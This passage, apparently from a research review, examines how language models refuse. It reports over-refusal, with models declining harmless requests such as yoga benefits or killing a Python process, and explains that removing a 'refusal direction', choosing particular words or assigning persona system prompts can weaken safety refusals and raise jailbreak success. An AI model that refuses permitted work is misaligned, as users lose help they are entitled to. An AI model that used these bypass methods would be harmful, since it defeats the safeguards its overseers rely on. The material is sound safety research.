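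In the opposite test, the researchers added the refusal direction r while the models processed 100 ordinary instructions that they normally answered, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers' intervention caused this refusal, even though the explanation sounds like a judgment about the request. A plausible reason given in a refusal is therefore weak evidence of why the model refused.

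Ablation changed little else. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average. But all 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and it may not represent refusal itself. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so subtracting the averages cannot separate a signal that a request is harmful from a signal to refuse it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger. Later experiments found separate signals for harm and refusal.

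### Several independent directions

A model can have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used an optimization method, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that passed both causal tests with few side effects. In all three families they found sets of up to five directions, at right angles to one another, whose positive mixtures also controlled refusal. They call such a set a *concept cone*. Larger Qwen models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

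A cone of refusal directions might still reflect a single mechanism. Two directions at right angles do not overlap at the layer where researchers measure them, but later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, *representational independence*, which requires that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

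They found several directions that were independent in this sense and affected refusal far more than random directions did, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of harmful answers rose as the researchers removed more of these directions together, which suggests that they contribute separately to refusal. The experiment is good evidence against the literal claim that one direction alone controls refusal, but it does not show how much each direction contributes when a model refuses in ordinary use.

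### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, for example because a request is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sets included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a human being.

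Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, directions from different samples of the same set had a similarity of about 0.95 or more, while directions from different sets typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The differences between sets are therefore too large to be sampling noise.

Adding the directions nevertheless affected behavior in much the same way. Joad and colleagues tested each direction at several strengths on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Some directions needed more strength than others, but those that produced similar rates of over-refusal also produced similar refusal rates on harmful prompts. The table shows this for five directions in Gemma 2 9B.

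| Direction derived from | Strength | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Requests with no determinate answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |

The refusal rates for harmful prompts are so close to 100% here that the directions had little room to differ. But the results were also similar at a strength of 10, where the 11 directions led Gemma to refuse 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of harmless ones.

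Raising the strength mainly lowered the refusal threshold. With the direction for help with crimes, going from a strength of 10 to 30 increased refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 98% and refusals of harmless ones from 22% to 66%. By the measures defined earlier, c fell from about −0.4 to −1.2, and d' also fell, from 2.4 to 1.6. Attaching the blank picture to prompts for Gemma-3-12B had the same kind of effect.

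Comparisons with the unsteered models are less reliable. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that each model had originally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. When they reran Llama 3 8B without steering, it refused only 26% of the harmless prompts, so the original 50% is a poor baseline.

The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. In Gemma, a language model judge classified 25 refusals for each direction. All 25 cited a lack of ability with the direction from questions that treat the model as human, and all 25 cited safety or ethics with the direction from professional advice. The pattern was less consistent in the other two models.

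Joad and colleagues explain these results using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, few of which are active at once. For each set of prompts, they listed the 1,000 features most closely associated with refusal. Any two lists from the same layer of Gemma shared between 731 and 977 features. Adding any of the directions would then activate many of the same features, while the remaining features would affect the wording of the response. Some of the overlap may come from the study's design, because most sets used the same harmless prompts for comparison.

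On a mix of all the categories, however, removing any one of the 11 directions undid only 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma and 14% to 39% in Llama 3. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 sets together undid 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama 3. Adding any one of the 11 directions can therefore be enough to make a model refuse, but none of them is necessary for every kind of refusal.

Mistaken refusals may depend on another signal. Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it had answered. The resulting direction was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but that the activations for mistaken refusals lay among those for ordinary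 requests that the model answered. If this holds more widely, a model that refuses a train booking after a user discloses depression may not be treating the booking as a weaker version of a harmful request.

### The same direction in other languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether refusals and the refusal direction carry over from English to other languages. The researchers machine-translated English instructions into 13 other languages and tested models on 572 harmful prompts in each language. Refusals often did not carry over. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

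The refusal direction, by contrast, worked well across languages. When Wang and colleagues removed a direction calculated from English prompts, the models answered far more harmful prompts in the other languages too. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had a similar effect in the three models tested, which then answered about 90% or more of the harmful prompts in languages where they had usually refused.

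Adding the English refusal direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful answers to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The direction does not seem to depend on English vocabulary, though it has less effect in a language where the model rarely refuses to begin with.

Wang and colleagues attribute models' lower refusal rates outside English to an earlier step, the recognition of harm. They scored how cleanly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But poor separation cannot be the whole explanation, because the model answered only 3.5% of the harmful prompts in German, even though it scored lower there than in Yoruba (0.32).

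### Larger and proprietary models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the largest that Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, which might have more varied or redundant mechanisms. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) found that the single-direction effect largely holds in an open model with 320 billion parameters, although some refusals remained, mostly in a few categories such as violence and hate.

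As of December 2026, no comparable result appears to have been published for the leading proprietary models. The tests require access to activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give ordinary users. A commercial product may also include separate safety software, which a direction inside the main model would not control.

### Whether one direction means shallow values

Arditi and colleagues conclude that a refusal mechanism simple enough to switch off by removing one direction raises concerns about the robustness of current safety training. Their results support that conclusion, but they don't show that the model has no real grasp of harm or that safety training gave it only a shallow habit of refusing. A building's smoke detectors may be crude or sophisticated, but if they all ring the same bell, cutting the wire to the bell silences them all. Similarly, removing the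 direction could stop refusals however well the model recognizes harm.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what the refusal decision depends on, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed while the model was learning to predict text and survived safety training. The refusal direction arose mostly during later training and had only a weak precursor. Removing it cut refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's performance on moral judgments (73% compared with 75%).

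The central experiment tested whether refusal depended on that moral knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite judgments, swapped parts of the activations within each pair, and measured how far the signals for refusal and moral judgment moved. Swapping only the part along 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping the part along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the full swap's effect on refusal. In this model, refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and very little on the wider moral knowledge.

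The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where exchanging moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgment. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the model's moral judgment accuracy from 75% to 60%. Two models of similar size can therefore differ in how much moral information they use when deciding whether to refuse, even if both refuse through a direction that researchers can remove.

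These measurements are preliminary. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for a closely related difference between refusal and judgment in OLMo included zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so it had little refusal behavior to explain. About three quarters of the input that moved its refusal signal lay outside the 16 moral directions and remains unidentified.

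A shared refusal direction means that unrelated cues could together cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt lies more than 5 units along this direction. A borderline request contributes 4 units, a mention of depression 0.7 and an alarming word 0.6. Adding either cue to the request keeps the total below 5, but adding both raises it to 5.3, so the model refuses. In a real network the contributions may not add up so neatly, but other experiments have found that single words and assigned personas also shift activations along a refusal direction, so the basic idea is plausible.

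Cues that act through the same direction also fail together. If a model's extra caution toward vulnerable users depends on the same direction as its ordinary refusals, anything that suppresses that direction removes both, so the extra caution is not an independent second layer of protection. *Risk and Refusal* found that ablation made replies to suicidal users riskier in several cases, which suggests this kind of shared dependence. DeepSeek 3.2 refused more often after a mental health disclosure, but the jailbreak eliminated those additional refusals along with all the others. A shared direction would explain that, but so would a jailbreak that stopped the model from recognizing harm.

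Written safety instructions can still keep some models cautious after the direction is removed. When Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 70B, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 requests without its standard safety instructions and 4.4% with them. The same instructions made little difference in two Qwen models. Where the instructions do help, they may work through one of the independent mechanisms that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

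Researchers could determine whether a particular cue acts through the refusal direction by combining ablation with matched pairs. They would measure how much the cue changes a model's refusals, then remove the direction and measure again. The model would still have to refuse some of the requests after ablation, since a refusal rate of zero leaves no difference to detect. If the cue's effect vanished, it must have depended on that direction. If some of the effect remained, the cue would also influence refusal in another way, and suppressing the direction would not be enough to remove the cue's protection.

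## Single words that raise or lower refusal

Some language models have refused harmless questions like "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program, apparently because of the word "kill". An alarming word is the simplest cue to study because researchers can add, remove or replace it without changing the rest of the prompt. This is much harder to do with a user's age or with distress that builds up over an hour.

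### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others describe violence with a harmless target (gutting a fish) or a harmless setting (a video game). The set also includes 200 harmful counterparts, written with as few changes as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

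In tests of the leading models of 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a harmless setting, although it mostly recognized the setting. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, but they were inconsistent. For example, the model explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but declined to help a user beat a partner at checkers. Mistral 7B refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also fully answered nearly two thirds of the harmful ones.

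Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to *lexical overfitting*, in which models learn simple rules tied to particular words. They inferred this from the models' behavior, since neither Meta nor Mistral had published its training data. They also caution that passing XSTest does not show that a model performs well more generally, because the questions are short, in English and limited to ten types.

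Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used XSTest on their own models, according to Bocconi University, where some of the test's creators worked. The test soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions properly, so they automated the writing of harder ones. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless.

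The finished benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts. About 1,000 of them, which at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, form a harder set called Hard-1K. This set remains difficult for small models. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models in the word study described below, refused 89% of its prompts. The benchmark also includes about 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

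Some of those refusals may be correct. In a check against expert labels, the three voting models accepted 16% of the harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that under 2% of the accepted prompts would be harmful, because few of the rewritten prompts were harmful in the first place. But at 1.8%, about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts would be harmful, which is more than Hard-1K contains. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so choosing prompts that several models had refused could have concentrated the mislabeled ones in Hard-1K.

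### Adding or replacing one word

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published *Which Words a Model Fears*, the most detailed measurement so far of how much single words affect refusal. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen3.5, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Each model answered every prompt at least ten times, and another language model checked each answer for a statement that the assistant could not or would not help.

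One experiment used 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused only some of the time, 39% on average. The researchers inserted a harm word unrelated to the request, and in a separate chat asked the model to name the word that did not belong. Even where the model could reliably identify the word, inserting it raised refusals by 33 percentage points at the end of the prompt, 31 at the start and 19 in the middle.

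Across 130 prompts given to all eight models, adding a harm word at the end raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. The rise was smallest in the smallest Qwen model and largest in the biggest, so this sensitivity does not seem to disappear as models grow, at least up to 27 billion parameters. All these prompts were harmful, so the additional refusals were correct.

This experiment compared each prompt with its unmodified version, so part of the rise could come from adding any stray word. Even an ordinary bio raised refusals in Yildirim's experiment. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in their later tests by adding a neutral word to the comparison prompt.

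They also tried the reverse, replacing one word in harmless Hard-1K prompts that a model had refused with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

Because a synonym can change what a prompt asks for, the researchers used two other language models to check whether the edited prompts still made the same request. One model judged that 61% did, and the other 79%. On the prompts that both models accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points. The wording effect is therefore real, but probably much smaller than the headline range suggests.

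### Separating the word from the prompt

Zhang and colleagues next examined what different harm words have in common inside the network. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each pair consisting of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as *bomb* and *garden*. They appended every word to every prompt and recorded the activation h at the assistant-start position. For prompt p and word pair w, they calculated the difference

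D(p,w) = h(p with harm word) − h(p with neutral word)

The subtraction cancels the content of the prompt and the effect of adding a word at all. The researchers then divided each difference into four parts:

D(p,w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p,w)

Here μ is the average over all 2,304 combinations. A(p) is the average for prompt p minus μ, and B(w) is the average for word pair w minus μ. The interaction I(p,w) is whatever remains.

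Suppose each difference were a single number, and two harm words shifted one prompt by 6 and 4 and a second prompt by 3 and 3. The overall average μ is 4. The first prompt averages 5, so its A is +1, and the first word averages 4.5, so its B is +0.5. Adding μ, A and B gives a predicted shift of 5.5 for the first prompt with the first word. The actual shift was 6, so the interaction is 0.5.

In Qwen3.5-4B, at one of the two tokens measured, the shared part μ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences, the prompts for 32%, the words for 15% and the interactions for 23%. The choice of harm word thus mattered less than the presence of one. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.82 or more with μ. But the large prompt component means that the same words affect some requests much more than others.

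With prompts and words that the researchers had left out when calculating the shared direction μ, the shift pointed the same way as μ in 95% of cases. Larger shifts along μ also went with larger increases in refusal (ρ = 0.65), even after the researchers removed the average effects of each prompt and each word. The researchers calculated μ from pairs of words attached to the same request, whereas the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

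### Changing the dose

To test whether the direction causes refusals, Zhang and colleagues added it to the activations in measured doses:

h' = h + aμ

A dose of a = 1 equals the average shift that a harm word produces in a given model. A dose of −1.5 reduced refusals of prompts with an inserted harm word by 9 to 28 points, undoing 41% to 92% of the word's effect. A dose of +1.5 raised refusals of the original prompts, without the harm word, by 4 to 39 points. Half the dose had a smaller effect in the same direction in all eight models. Random directions of the same length changed refusals by at most 2 points.

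In further tests on Qwen3.5-4B, a dose of −3 lowered refusals of the harmless prompts in Hard-1K from 88.6% to 67.1% and refusals of OR-Bench's harmful prompts from 98.6% to 94.5%. By the measures defined earlier, c rose from −1.7 to −1.0, while d' rose only from 1.0 to 1.2. (The paper reports the refusal rates but not c or d'.) The direction thus mainly controls how readily the model refuses, as the blank picture did in Gemma-3-12B.

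In Qwen3.5-4B, attention from the assistant-start position was no higher to a harm word than to its neutral partner. Most of the shift (73%) came from the network's *MLP* blocks, which process each token's activation separately, and nearly all of it arose in the later layers, although the network registers the word early.

### A score for 71,583 words

Using the direction, Zhang and colleagues could score any word without collecting refusals for it. They appended each of 71,583 English words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused and averaged how far each word moved the activations along the direction. Rankings from two halves of the prompts correlated at 0.95, so the order was stable.

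Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes score highest. Words about weapons and hacking score lower, but still high. Words that name a literary style or a tone of voice score lowest.

However, a word's score also depends on the prompts used to measure it. The researchers made a second table from 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refused, and its ranking correlated with the first table's at only 0.32. The word *bomb* was at the 97th percentile in the first table and the 70th in the second.

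Zhang and colleagues appended the ten highest-scoring words in this second table to 20 plainly harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the user's request, which complicates the idea that it was reacting to a meaningless surface feature. The model can pick out a stray word when asked, but when it answers the prompt, it interprets the word as part of a different and more worrying request.

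The ten lowest-scoring words, all of them style words, reduced refusals by 19 points on harmful prompts and by 30 points on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. The model then carried out the request in the style the word named. Before they had the table of word scores, the researchers had chosen 24 words they expected to reassure a model, including words that suggest authorization, education, professional use or fiction. None of these groups lowered refusals significantly, and words suggesting that the material would stay contained raised them by 7.5 points. The test used only single words, so it does not show how a model would respond to a full sentence claiming authorization.

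To test the table on new prompts, the researchers drew 40 words from across it and appended them to prompts that a model refused about half the time. Half of these prompts were harmful. In Qwen3.5-4B, words from the bottom 1% of the table lowered refusals by 16.5 points and words from the top 1% raised them by 36.7 points, and refusals rose steadily in between. In the other seven models, each with its own table, the gap between the top and bottom words was 32 to 71 points. The eight tables agreed only partly, but 60 words ranked in the top 1% of all of them.

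The table was less useful for choosing synonyms. Replacing the highest-scoring word in a refused Hard-1K prompt with its lowest-scoring synonym reduced refusals by 5 to 29 points, but a random harmless synonym reduced them by 4 to 24. A word's effect again depended on the request around it. The shift that the replacement caused in that prompt predicted the change in refusals (ρ between 0.31 and 0.80), while the difference between the two words' scores did not.

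### How training creates the triggers

Other experiments show that safety training can cause this sensitivity, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Kim and Kim fine-tuned five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 harmful requests, with answers that explained the danger. For each copy, they added a stock refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose request contained the word chosen for that copy (*drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* or *shoot*). They then asked each copy harmless questions containing these words, 50 for each word.

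Each copy answered fewer questions containing its chosen word than a model trained without stock refusals did. The drop was 10 percentage points for *drug*, 6 for *kill*, 24 for *money*, 12 for *steal* and 16 for *shoot*. The figure for *money* is misleading, because all the other copies also dropped 18 points on those questions. The drop for *kill* was three questions. But all five words showed a decline, and the copies differed only in which requests had received the stock refusal, so the experiment is good evidence that a fixed refusal can become attached to a word.

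The fixed opening may matter as much as the refusal itself. In another version, Kim and Kim began every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!" instead of an apology. Compliance with XSTest's harmless questions fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Using the same opening for every harmful request seems to encourage the model to learn when to use it from whatever those requests have in common.

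*Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked this process during training. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that only looked harmful rose together. The paper attributes the spread of refusals to harmless prompts to the similarity between the two kinds of prompt, which stayed high and roughly constant throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the models to refuse without teaching them to tell the two kinds apart.

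Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts of harmful training requests *refusal triggers*. These include everyday actions, phrases such as "Can you help me", and single words. In a version of Llama 2 trained only on refusals, the harmless questions that the model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did.

Their remedy replaces the ordinary instructions in the training data with harmless examples derived from these triggers. The table has more results for the Llama 3 model discussed earlier.

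| Test | Before safety training | With ordinary instructions | With trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (Koala), refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Database questions, refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench requests, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench Hard-1K, refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench), answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI), answered | 85% | 0% | 2% |

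The paper describes refusals as falling below their level before safety training, but in these results they remain well above it. Besides reducing refusals, the remedy helped the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. With ordinary instructions, the model refused the harmless Hard-1K prompts as often as the harmful SORRY-Bench ones. With the trigger examples, it refused 59% of the Hard-1K prompts and 92% of the SORRY-Bench ones.

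The improvement was greatest on requests with nothing suspicious about them, such as database questions, and smallest on prompts written to look harmful. A model trained with reinforcement learning, in which it was rewarded for safe answers, showed a similar split. With ordinary instructions, it refused 2% of database questions but 98% of Hard-1K prompts. With the trigger examples, it refused 57% of Hard-1K prompts, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests it answered rose from 8% to 25%.

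### Harmful requests without alarming words

If refusals depended mainly on alarming words, a model should usually answer harmful requests that lack them. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by varying harm and alarming wording separately, with 120 prompts in each of the four groups. Kwon preregistered the experiment and fixed the list of alarming words and the labels before looking at the results. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful instructions, some of which contain no alarming words. The table shows how many prompts the model refused in each group.

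| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

The model did not need an alarming word to refuse a harmful request. The gap between 59% and 8% suggests that such words still caused many mistaken refusals, but Kwon treats it as an upper bound on their effect because the two sets of harmless prompts differ in more than vocabulary. The prompts with alarming words all came from XSTest, and the plain ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The harmful groups do not have this problem, because both came from AdvBench.

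A small effect of wording would not show up when both refusal rates are 100%, so Kwon repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them and 12% of harmless prompts with them. Harm again mattered far more than wording. If these groups also had 120 prompts each, the 7-point difference between the harmful groups is slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

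### When a word decides

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues if a word adds a limited amount to a model's overall estimate of danger. In the threshold model described earlier, suppose that one word raises that estimate by one standard deviation. The refusal rate would then rise from 50% to 84% for a borderline prompt and from 0.1% to about 2% for a plainly harmless one. It would barely change for a blatantly harmful prompt that the model already refused 99.9% of the time. The measured effect of the same word would therefore depend heavily on which prompts an experiment used.

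The experiments differ in this way. AdvBench requests are very clearly harmful, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of them. Zhang and colleagues mostly chose prompts that a model refused some of the time, or harmless prompts that it refused by mistake. Their experiment on OR-Bench's harmful prompts is closer to Kwon's. Replacing the word that named the harm lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, but by only 1 to 10 points where both checking models agreed that the request was still the same. Kwon's 7-point change with SmolLM2 falls within that range. The answers became at most 4 points more harmful.

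In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) plotted the activations of several models in two dimensions. Prompts from OR-Bench's Hard-1K subset often lay between clearly harmless and clearly harmful ones. Many of the other OR-Bench prompts lay among the harmless ones, and models refused few of them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, by contrast, found that mistakenly refused prompts lay among the requests that a model normally answers. Where over-refused prompts appear may depend on the model and on how researchers reduce the activations from thousands of dimensions to a few.

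A network that is sensitive to a word can still take its context into account. In XSTest, a harmless question and its harmful counterpart often share the same most alarming word, such as *kill*. Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of question lay at different points along the word direction. Their positions were enough to tell a random harmless question from a random harmful one 94% to nearly 100% of the time. A model can therefore distinguish killing a process from killing a person and still refuse both if its refusal threshold is low enough.

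Wording generally matters only for requests near the refusal boundary, but the strongest words also affect ordinary requests. In Qwen3.5-4B, the top ten words raised refusals of ordinary requests from about 1% to between 26% and 58%, a shift of roughly two standard deviations. These were extreme words that the model treated as part of the request. Most alarming-sounding words have less effect. In Zhang and colleagues' table, made from ordinary prompts, many words for weapons, drugs and hacking ranked near the middle of the vocabulary.

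The first of the four tests set out at the beginning was whether refusals follow harm when wording varies. Small models therefore pass this test when the harm is obvious, but often fail it on ambiguous requests, where a user is most likely to need careful judgment.

### Detectors that learned phrasing

Some developers add a separate detector to catch harmful requests. One type is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to label a prompt as harmful or harmless from a model's activations. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that such probes can learn surface features too, even though they might be expected to draw on the model's understanding of the whole prompt instead of on individual words.

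The probes used activations from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their accuracy was at least 98% on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but it fell sharply on other datasets. For example, probes trained to separate Alpaca from one set of harmful questions recognized between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, depending on the model and the training set. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases also reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, so high scores there did not require understanding harm.

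Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that detected harm should have classified these cleaned prompts as harmless. The researchers then had the cleaned prompts reworded with a different sentence structure. The table shows the probes' accuracy when the harmless training data came from Alpaca.

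| Model | Harmful dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

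The probe's 20.6% accuracy on cleaned prompts means it labeled nearly 80% of these harmless requests harmful. It stopped when the phrasing changed, so it had learned how the harmful dataset was written. Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 99.8% of the harmless ones, so they could evidently use information about harm that the probes missed. The failure therefore reflects how the researchers trained the probes more than what the activations contain. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in style as well as in harm, and a probe can separate them by either. Changing the type of classifier or the layer did not solve the problem.

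Not every probe fails this badly. In Kwon's experiment, a probe trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions gave harmful prompts an average score of 0.98, with or without alarming words, and gave XSTest's harmless questions an average of 0.23. But the harmful prompts came from the same collection as the training data, and the probes of Wang and colleagues also did well under that condition.

The cleaned prompts closely resemble the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues extracted. Training on such prompts helped their models, and it might also help a probe, because the probe could rely less on style if the harmful and harmless examples had matching phrasing. Anyone who uses a probe as evidence that a model recognizes harm should at least test it on such pairs.

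## System prompts that give the model a personality

Companies that build products on a language model often use the system prompt to give it a personality or a job, such as that of a cheerful shopping assistant or a patient math tutor. This text can act as a cue, just as a stray harm word can. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five personality descriptions unrelated to safety. With one, the share of jailbroken requests that a model answered rose from 2% to 58%. With another, a different model's share fell from 54% to 2%.

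### The same attacks with different personalities

Safety benchmarks usually give one attack success rate for each combination of model and jailbreak. Park and colleagues treat the rate as a function of three things:

ASR(m, a, s)

Here m is the model, a is the attack and s is the context already given to the model. A conventional benchmark keeps s at the default setup, so it cannot measure how much the context matters.

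The researchers varied the system prompt using descriptions based on the Big Five, a standard model of personality in psychology. Each prompt described someone high in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. In the default setup, they used three existing methods, PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN, to prepare jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They sent the same jailbreaks to seven open models with and without each personality. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only those with the highest harm rating counted as successes.

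Without a jailbreak, no harmful request succeeded with any personality. A developer who tested only direct requests would conclude that the personality made no difference. With a jailbreak, success rates could differ greatly between personalities, as this selection (in percent) shows.

| Model and attack | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
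| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B, LAA | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 8 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Vicuna-7B, LAA | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. That count makes the effect look more one-sided than it was. With five personalities, the highest rate will often exceed the default by chance, and in nine of the 18 cases it did so by no more than two requests out of 50. At least one personality also lowered the rate in 12 of the 21 combinations. Averaged over all 105 combinations of personality, model and attack, the change was only 0.4 percentage points. (The paper gives the individual rates but not this average.)

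The jump from 2% to 58% held up on a larger set of 520 AdvBench requests, where conscientiousness raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 1.5% to 54%. But on two other collections of harmful requests, the same attack on the same model had a success rate of 0% with every personality. The low starting rate also depended on Park and colleagues having the models always choose the most probable next token. When they allowed more randomness, the attack succeeded 20% of the time without any personality, and the differences between personalities narrowed.

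To summarize how much a model's resistance varies, the researchers propose a *State Sensitivity Indicator*:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates)

Under LAA, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar default rates (88% and 90%) but scores of 0.88 and 0.62. The score is a useful warning that one measurement is not enough, but it doesn't distinguish changes that make a model safer from changes that make it less safe. Llama-3.1-8B gets the worse score because several personalities made it safer.

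### Why no trait is safe in itself

Every personality raised the success rate in some combinations and lowered it in others. The table, calculated from the same results, counts these changes across the 21 combinations and gives the largest in percentage points.

| Personality | Raised success | Lowered success | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 13 | 5 | 24 | 8 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 8 | 56 | 12 |
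| Extraversion | 13 | 6 | 14 | 52 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 9 | 10 | 52 |
| Neuroticism | 12 | 5 | 42 | 18 |

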